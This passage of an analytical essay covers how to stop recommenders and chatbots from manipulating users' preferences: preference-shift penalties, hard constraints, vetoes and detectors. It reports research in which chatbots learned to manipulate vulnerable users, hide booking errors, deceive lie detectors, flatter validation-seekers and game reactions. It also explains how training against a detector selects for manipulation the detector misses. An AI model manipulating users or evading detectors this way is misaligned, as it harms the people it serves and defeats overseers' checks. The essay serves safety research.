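| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
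| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, at 7.49, but its choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss of about 30% of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree.

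Of these two long-term recommenders, the unpenalised one earned 2.21 more engagement, but its two distances added up to 16.37 more. The penalised recommender is therefore the better of the two if the penalty strength λ on each distance is above 2.21/16.37, or about 0.14. The researchers set λ to one third, so a company in their simulation could have used a much weaker penalty and still had reason to prefer the safer recommender. Some intermediate recommender might have kept more of the engagement.

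The rise in the sum mainly shows that the training worked, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. Better evidence comes from plots of the users' tastes, which stayed closer to both baselines under the penalised long-term recommender. The simulation included nothing like the useful lesson, so it tested whether a penalty can prevent an unwanted shift but not how much legitimate influence the penalty blocks.

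Carroll and colleagues expected the penalty to block some legitimate influence, because their list of safe shifts is incomplete. For example, it would probably count a pupil's new love of mathematics against his AI tutor. They also warned against relying only on people's initial preferences, because a recommender could then do best by keeping their tastes from changing.

The random baseline can also cause misses. The user whose feed has few silent films and many cookery clips would also see mostly cookery clips in a random selection from that catalogue, so her "natural" taste might move towards them too. The penalty would then allow the change, and it could even penalise a recommender that kept finding her silent films. Ashton and Franklin called the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but its execution lacking, partly because the baseline doesn't account for which changes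 users want for themselves.

### When the user model is wrong

A real developer would not know exactly how its users' preferences change, so it would have to use a learned model of its users both to train the recommender and to measure the shift. In a test by Carroll and colleagues, a penalised recommender trained on the learned model did almost as well with the simulated users as one trained on those users directly, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 16.05.

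The learned model was less reliable for the unpenalised long-term recommender, estimating a sum of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. For the penalised recommender, it estimated 14.87 when the true figure was 16.05. It still ranked the two correctly, so a developer could use it to choose between them.

A developer setting λ also needs to know the size of the shift, and the learned model's estimates of it were far off. For the unpenalised recommender, the two estimated distances add up to about 7.8, less than half the true total of 16.2. For the penalised recommender, the estimated total is 1.4, although the true one is slightly below zero. The model therefore understated the difference between the harmful, unpenalised recommender and the safe, penalised one. Raising λ can't correct this error, because it multiplies both estimates by the same factor.

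The method also depends on its assumption about how people choose. A man who clicks on angry videos because they upset him may look the same to the model as one who enjoys them. When the researchers gave the model a moderately wrong choice rule, its estimates of people's preferences were still nearly as good as possible, but larger errors made them worse. A developer can get some warning of a wrong rule, because it also tends to predict people's choices less well. But different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, in which case even perfect predictions don't show that the model has inferred people's preferences correctly.

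The simulated records were also unusually helpful because half of them came from a recommender that showed a random feed 80% of the time. The model was therefore trained on responses to something close to the natural baseline. A company that has always personalised its feeds would have to guess how its users' preferences would develop without personalisation.

### Bob, Diana and a formal model of changing rewards

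Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step, the AI system's action can change both the outside world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores every possible action, including those taken while the person is in a different state.

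Suppose an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In his original cognitive state, he gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy material. Once converted, he gives 100 to seeing the material and −100 to being left alone. The system maximises the total of Bob's scores, with each step scored according to his state at that step. Over three steps, it gets 30 points by leaving him alone and 100 by converting him (−100, then 100 twice). Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. The system therefore converts Bob in both cases, because his later scores more than offset the initial −100.

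A strong enough penalty can protect Bob. Suppose the measured shift is 1 for every step he spends converted. In the three-step version, conversion earns an extra 70 points for a shift of 2, so λ must exceed 35. In the ten-step version, it earns an extra 700 points for a shift of 9, so λ must exceed about 78. The required value approaches 90 as the number of steps grows. A developer who chose λ in tests with short conversations could therefore find it too low for a companion chatbot that people use for years.

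Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired again. They gave both cases the same numbers, so any λ that protects Bob also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her. The same is true of any other formula that protects Bob using only those numbers.

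Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, though Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that others would call the trainer paternalistic. A critic could reply that the two cases look identical only because the numbers leave out something important, such as whether Diana has long wanted to be fitter, and that adding this information would distinguish them. The researchers accept this in principle, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people in practice. Diana's case shows that a designer needs to know more than how much someone changed and how satisfied she is at each point, but it doesn't show that Bob's case is unsolvable.

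### Eight objectives and their errors

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give a system when preferences can change, and worked out what each would lead the system to do in several small examples. Besides Bob's case, the table uses the man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a clickbait example in which a user likes the first sensational headline but then stops trusting the recommendations. The researchers considered all three influences undesirable, though they said readers might disagree.

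| Objective | Whose preferences count | Converts Bob? | Pushes the poet? | Serves clickbait? | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Misses |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes | No | Misses |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | Yes | Both |
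| Myopic reward | The person's at present, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No | No | Blocks |
| Unanimous approval | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | No | No | No | Blocks |

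(The last column is a judgement based on the weaknesses that the researchers describe. They call the unanimous rule ParetoUD.)

Common training methods resemble the objectives that tend to miss manipulation. Training a recommender on clicks over a long period roughly maximises real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Final reward is worse for Bob, because if he judges the whole interaction after his conversion, converting him increases the reward even in a single step.

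Using initial preferences protects Bob only if he does not believe in conspiracies at the start. If he already does when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy material, and if he later loses interest, it will try to convert him back. The therapy chatbot that encourages Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought has the same problem, but Bob's system also works against his recovery. Using natural preferences allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but gives no credit for a change that only the system could bring about, such as the pupil's love of mathematics.

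The penalised objective from 2022 in effect adds real-time, initial and natural rewards. With equal weights, the sum protects Bob, because the initial and natural rewards both count heavily against his conversion. It protects the poet less, because those two terms favour pushing him towards the life he will hate.

A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, has no reason to displease a user now to make them enthusiastic later. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, so myopia encourages it, and YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid it. A tutor that can't plan beyond the next reply may also fail to teach anything that takes ten lessons. Carroll and colleagues found that neither short nor long horizons reliably prevent unwanted influence. They also proved that, in a fairly broad class of cases, a system maximising real-time reward will change people's preferences if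 it plans far enough ahead. The main condition is that the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could have been without it.

The two strictest rules avoid all three bad outcomes, mostly by having the system do nothing. Constrained real-time reward requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would if the system never acted. Unanimous approval is a little more flexible, allowing influence if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers the result at least as good as inaction. The designer then picks a passing policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This rule also led to inaction in four of the paper's five main and supplementary examples.

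A unanimity rule would permit the mathematics tutor if the pupil who only wants to pass his exam has no objection to enjoying the subject. But if any version of him would resent the hours he spent on it, the tutor has to stop. Each additional version is another that could object, so a designer who tries to imagine every way the pupil might turn out will end up permitting very little.

These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The paper also assumes that the designer knows everyone's reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information. That seems right for deciding whose preferences should count, but errors in measuring reward functions and their changes could easily matter more when choosing between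 objectives in practice.

### Soft penalties, hard constraints and vetoes

With a soft penalty, a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty for a shift in preferences. A developer can instead set a limit on the shift and maximise reward within it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use such constraints for any requirement that isn't negotiable. A penalty coefficient only sets the trade-off between reward and the penalised quantity, so a developer who wants a particular level of that quantity has to find the right coefficient by trial and error. In one example, it took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target of switching off half of a network's parameters.

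Sometimes no value of the penalty coefficient λ leads to the best choice within the developer's limit on influence. One of their examples can be read as a system whose training loss is cos x and whose influence on users is sin x, where x can be anything from 0° to 90°. If the developer allows an influence of at most 0.5, the best choice is x = 30°, with a loss of about 0.87. But minimising cos x + λ sin x gives an influence of 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1, so raising λ never produces an influence of 0.5.

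A common remedy is to adjust λ during training. When measured influence exceeds the limit the developer has chosen, λ rises in proportion to the excess. When influence is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated limit helps with accountability, because anyone can check whether a system meets it, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement, but can pass for routine tuning.

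A hard limit on preference change doesn't help when the measure doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. In the first example of this section, the manipulation and the lesson each shifted preferences by 2 units. If the developer allows a total shift of 2, the system can use only one of them, and it will choose the manipulation because that yields more reward.

A limit on the average shift can also miss manipulation that affects few users. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate the 2% of users who would reward it. If each of those users shifts by 2 units and nobody else changes, the average shift is 0.04. That is within a limit of 0.05, so the developer would have no reason to act, and the adjustable λ could fall to zero. A fixed penalty on each conversation works better here, because λ above 1.5 deters the manipulation however few people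 it affects. The developer could also apply the limit to each user separately, but would then need a reliable measurement for every user.

Williams and colleagues used a veto when they discarded conversations that a second language model classified as harmful. A high reward from the user could not prevent this. In that respect, a veto is closer to the thresholds for deployed detectors than to a penalty. But discarding a conversation only prevents the model from learning from it. Their variant that trained the model against the rejected conversations is closer to a penalty.

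The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the veto was clearly best, and in the booking task the model steered users more subtly instead. The results don't show how a penalty on preference change would have performed, because the judge checked the text for harm and did not measure what users came to want.

The choice between the three methods should depend on what the developer is measuring. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and for one goal among several. A penalty therefore suits preference change in general, since some of it is good and nobody knows the right amount. But a developer should not let extra thumbs-up offset encouraging a user to self-harm. A veto or a hard limit is better for such harms, provided the detector rarely mistakes honest advice for them.

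### Tests beyond simulated recommenders

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested a preference-change penalty in a language model or with real users. The closest published work penalises bad replies rather than changes in what people want.

A language model can learn to raise its score in training without giving better answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having another language model periodically read samples of the output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the scoring seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. The method suppressed these habits, which spread to most responses without it. This suggests that developers can apply and revise judged penalties throughout a language model's training. However, these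 penalties target habits visible in the response, and a change in someone's preferences may show up only in what they do weeks later.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models on the "Love" reactions that real users gave to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The training combined a reward model that predicted these reactions with one for helpfulness and one that penalised harmful replies. None of the three was designed to measure changes in users' preferences. If a chatbot slowly made someone more dependent on its praise without saying anything harmful, the reaction model might reward it and the safety model might not penalise it.

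A company with real users could test the main idea without training a new model. It could give a random group of consenting users a feed with no personalisation for several months, then compare how their tastes changed with how everyone else's did. That would replace the simulated natural baseline with a measured one. The company would also have to ask people which of their new tastes they were glad to have. Otherwise, it could measure how much a penalty reduced the shift in tastes, but not how much of the lost influence had been welcome.

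## What happens when a system is trained against its detector

Developers usually measure a detector's miss rate on a fixed set of labelled conversations. Once they use the detector in training, that figure becomes too low. The system earns reward for replies that users approve of and the detector lets through, so a manipulative reply earns reward only when the detector misses it. Training therefore makes missed manipulation more common, even though the detector hasn't changed.

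### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of a model's possible replies are manipulative and the detector misses 20% of those. A reply picked at random will then be missed manipulation 0.2% of the time. Now suppose that training in effect compares 100 independent candidate replies, discards the ones the detector flags and reinforces whichever of the rest earns the most reward. If manipulation always pays best, a manipulative reply wins whenever the detector has missed at least one among the 100. The probability of that is

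1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

The table shows how this figure depends on the number of candidates and the miss rate.

| Candidates compared | Missed manipulation wins, 20% miss rate | Missed manipulation wins, 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 10% |

To hold the figure to 1% with 100 candidates, the developer needs a miss rate near 1%. For a detector with a d′ of 2, lowering the miss rate from 20% to 1% raises the false-positive rate from about 12% to about 63%. A detector would need a d′ of about 3.5 to miss only 1% while flagging 12% of legitimate replies, which is higher than any detector compared earlier scored.

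The detector's flags would give no warning. Before training, the detector flags about 13% of the model's replies. If the trained model gives only replies like the winners, it flags none. Its recall on the new model's manipulation is then zero, although it still catches 80% of the manipulation in the old test set.

Several of the example's assumptions make the figure too high. Candidate replies to the same question resemble one another, so they are not independent. If manipulative replies came up with only 1% of questions, a missed one could be selected in at most 1% of conversations. Manipulative replies also don't always score highest. If they did so with only 2% of users, the rate would be 18% for those users but about 0.4% overall.

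Many training methods compare far fewer than 100 replies at a time, but they do it repeatedly. Choosing the best of five gives only 1% after one round. If the model learned to reproduce each round's winners perfectly, four rounds would match choosing the best of 625, and the figure would reach 71%. Real training changes a model much less in each round, and developers often penalise it for moving far from its starting behaviour.

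Experiments with lie detectors suggest that the miss rate strongly affects how deceptive the trained model becomes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a model trained with GRPO, which compares several of the model's own replies, answered most queries deceptively when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Deception rose much less with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

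### Vulnerable users in simulation

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues were the first to show that chatbots can learn from user feedback to manipulate selected users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests, and trained it as a life coach, a booking assistant, a general adviser and a partner for political discussion. In each round, simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers used the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

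In the life-coach setting, the vulnerable users had profiles implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. In one variant, the only visible difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, but the model still learned which users to encourage in harmful habits. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with everyone else.

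In the life-coach and political settings, the judge filtered much of the harmful material out of the training data, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. The subtler steering in the booking task was to discourage people from booking at all. The judge often missed this, even though it was given the tool's error messages and told that hiding an error from the user was deception. A test set built from the original model's replies would have contained little of this behaviour.

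The researchers also mixed in ordinary safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the life-coach setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Later experiments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models, comparing five replies to each message. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the life-coach setting (rank correlation with size: −0.84), but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). In the life-coach setting, the larger models found harmless replies that scored well, so manipulation did not always earn the highest reward.

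Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model's earlier safety training gives some protection when the model learns only from its own replies, because training can't reinforce manipulation the model never produces. This weakens the worked example, which assumes a steady supply of manipulative candidates. But the protection has limits, since the lie-detector experiments also used GRPO and ended with widespread deception when the detector missed enough lies.

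A model that can't identify vulnerable users may change how it treats everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault in a dispute.

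Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three or four points. The model became more likely to clear both blameworthy and blameless posters, but its d′ for telling them apart did not fall. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate rose 11 points for blameworthy posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

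When the model could see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted users who wanted validation instead. Clearing someone of blame isn't always manipulation, but doing it to a person who asked for the truth is close to flattering the man with the restaurant plan.

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions offers evidence from real users, although it measured changes in style and not manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that giving predicted reactions a weight of 0.1 in training increased actual reactions by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. A weight of 0.3 increased reactions by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. The researchers saw obvious gaming only at the higher weight, where the model kept saying goodbye because people often send a heart at the end of a chat. But at the lower weight, the share of replies containing "bye" had already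 risen from 0.72% to 2.0%, an increase no one would have noticed by reading a few conversations.

### A stricter threshold

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) recommends high recall during training, even at a high false-positive rate. Its experiments used one small model and did not concern manipulation, but the same policy is worth considering here because a false positive in training doesn't leave a user waiting for an answer. Even at a false-positive rate of 63%, the model could still learn from about 37 of every 100 legitimate candidates.

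The detector's mistakes are probably systematic. A detector that reacts to alarming language, for example, will repeatedly discard honest warnings until the model stops giving them. A stricter threshold therefore risks blocking whole kinds of legitimate influence, whereas random mistakes would waste little more than the developer's computing time.

The same paper advises choosing judges whose errors don't coincide. If the developer discarded every reply that either of two fully independent judges flagged, and each judge had a d′ of 2 and a miss rate of 10%, they would miss only 1% of manipulation and block about 42% of legitimate replies. A single judge with the same d′ would block about 63% at that 1% miss rate. Judges built on similar language models will share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

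### Removing the reward for influence

A developer can also stop rewarding the model for users' approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing commercial chatbots, concludes that predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting are unsuitable for direct optimisation. One reason is that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team kept the predictions as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces their influence but doesn't remove it, because the process in the worked example also consists of ranking candidates and keeping the best.

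A substitute reward can create the same incentive. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with another model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater wasn't told what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. When the share of validation-seekers rose from 0% to 50%, the rate at which the trained model cleared blameworthy posters who had asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The conversation included the users' responses, so the rater probably favoured replies that had pleased them.

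Some flattery also comes from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present before they were trained on preferences between replies. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This suggests that removing user ratings would leave much of the problem in place, though it doesn't contradict the simulations, which repeatedly optimised a model for its users' reactions.

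Removing the reward could also reduce legitimate influence. The woman with the savings might give a thumbs-up to the comparison that changed her mind, and a developer who ignores all such ratings loses one way to reward the model for frank comparisons.

### Keeping a detector out of training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, argues for using a detector only to check finished models. In its example, 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains new models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains a model to pass, the chance may stay near 10%, because in this example a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

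At those rates the developer would need between five and six full training runs, on average, to find a model that passed. The post concedes that the method helps much less when aligned models are rarer or the test is weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader objected that training methods may tend to succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

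A reserved detector can also become less reliable if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes. These adjustments too select for manipulation the detector misses, though far more slowly than training against it would. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. Reserving the best detector leaves training with a weaker one, so the model may learn more manipulation before anyone checks. The check can also wrongly reject a good model, which blocks all the legitimate influence it would have had.

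Some later experiments followed this practice. Eshuijs and colleagues used one language model to provide the reward and another to measure harm, and compared the second model's scores with those of three human annotators. Zhang and colleagues used judges from two model families, one of which was also the family of the simulated users. The judge from the other family is the more independent check, and its scores showed a slightly larger effect.

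### Measuring again after each training run

Training changes which manipulation the model produces, so the developer needs to measure the detector's error rates again after every run, using a random sample of the new model's replies. If labellers find no manipulation in 300 of these replies, the developer can be about 95% confident that the model manipulates in fewer than 1% of its replies, provided that the labellers can recognise manipulation.

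A random sample can still miss harm to a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, 300 conversations will include only about six such users, so the developer should sample them separately. Williams and colleagues add that the test conversations should resemble those used in training, because a model may manipulate only when it meets cues it learned in training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, their model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks.

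Labelling a model's new outputs makes it easier to find missed manipulation than blocked legitimate influence. If a developer adds every newly discovered tactic to the detector and trains the model against it again, the detector may become steadily stricter. The labelled sample won't show which honest advice has disappeared, because the model no longer gives it. To find those losses, the developer has to put the same questions to the earlier model and compare the answers.
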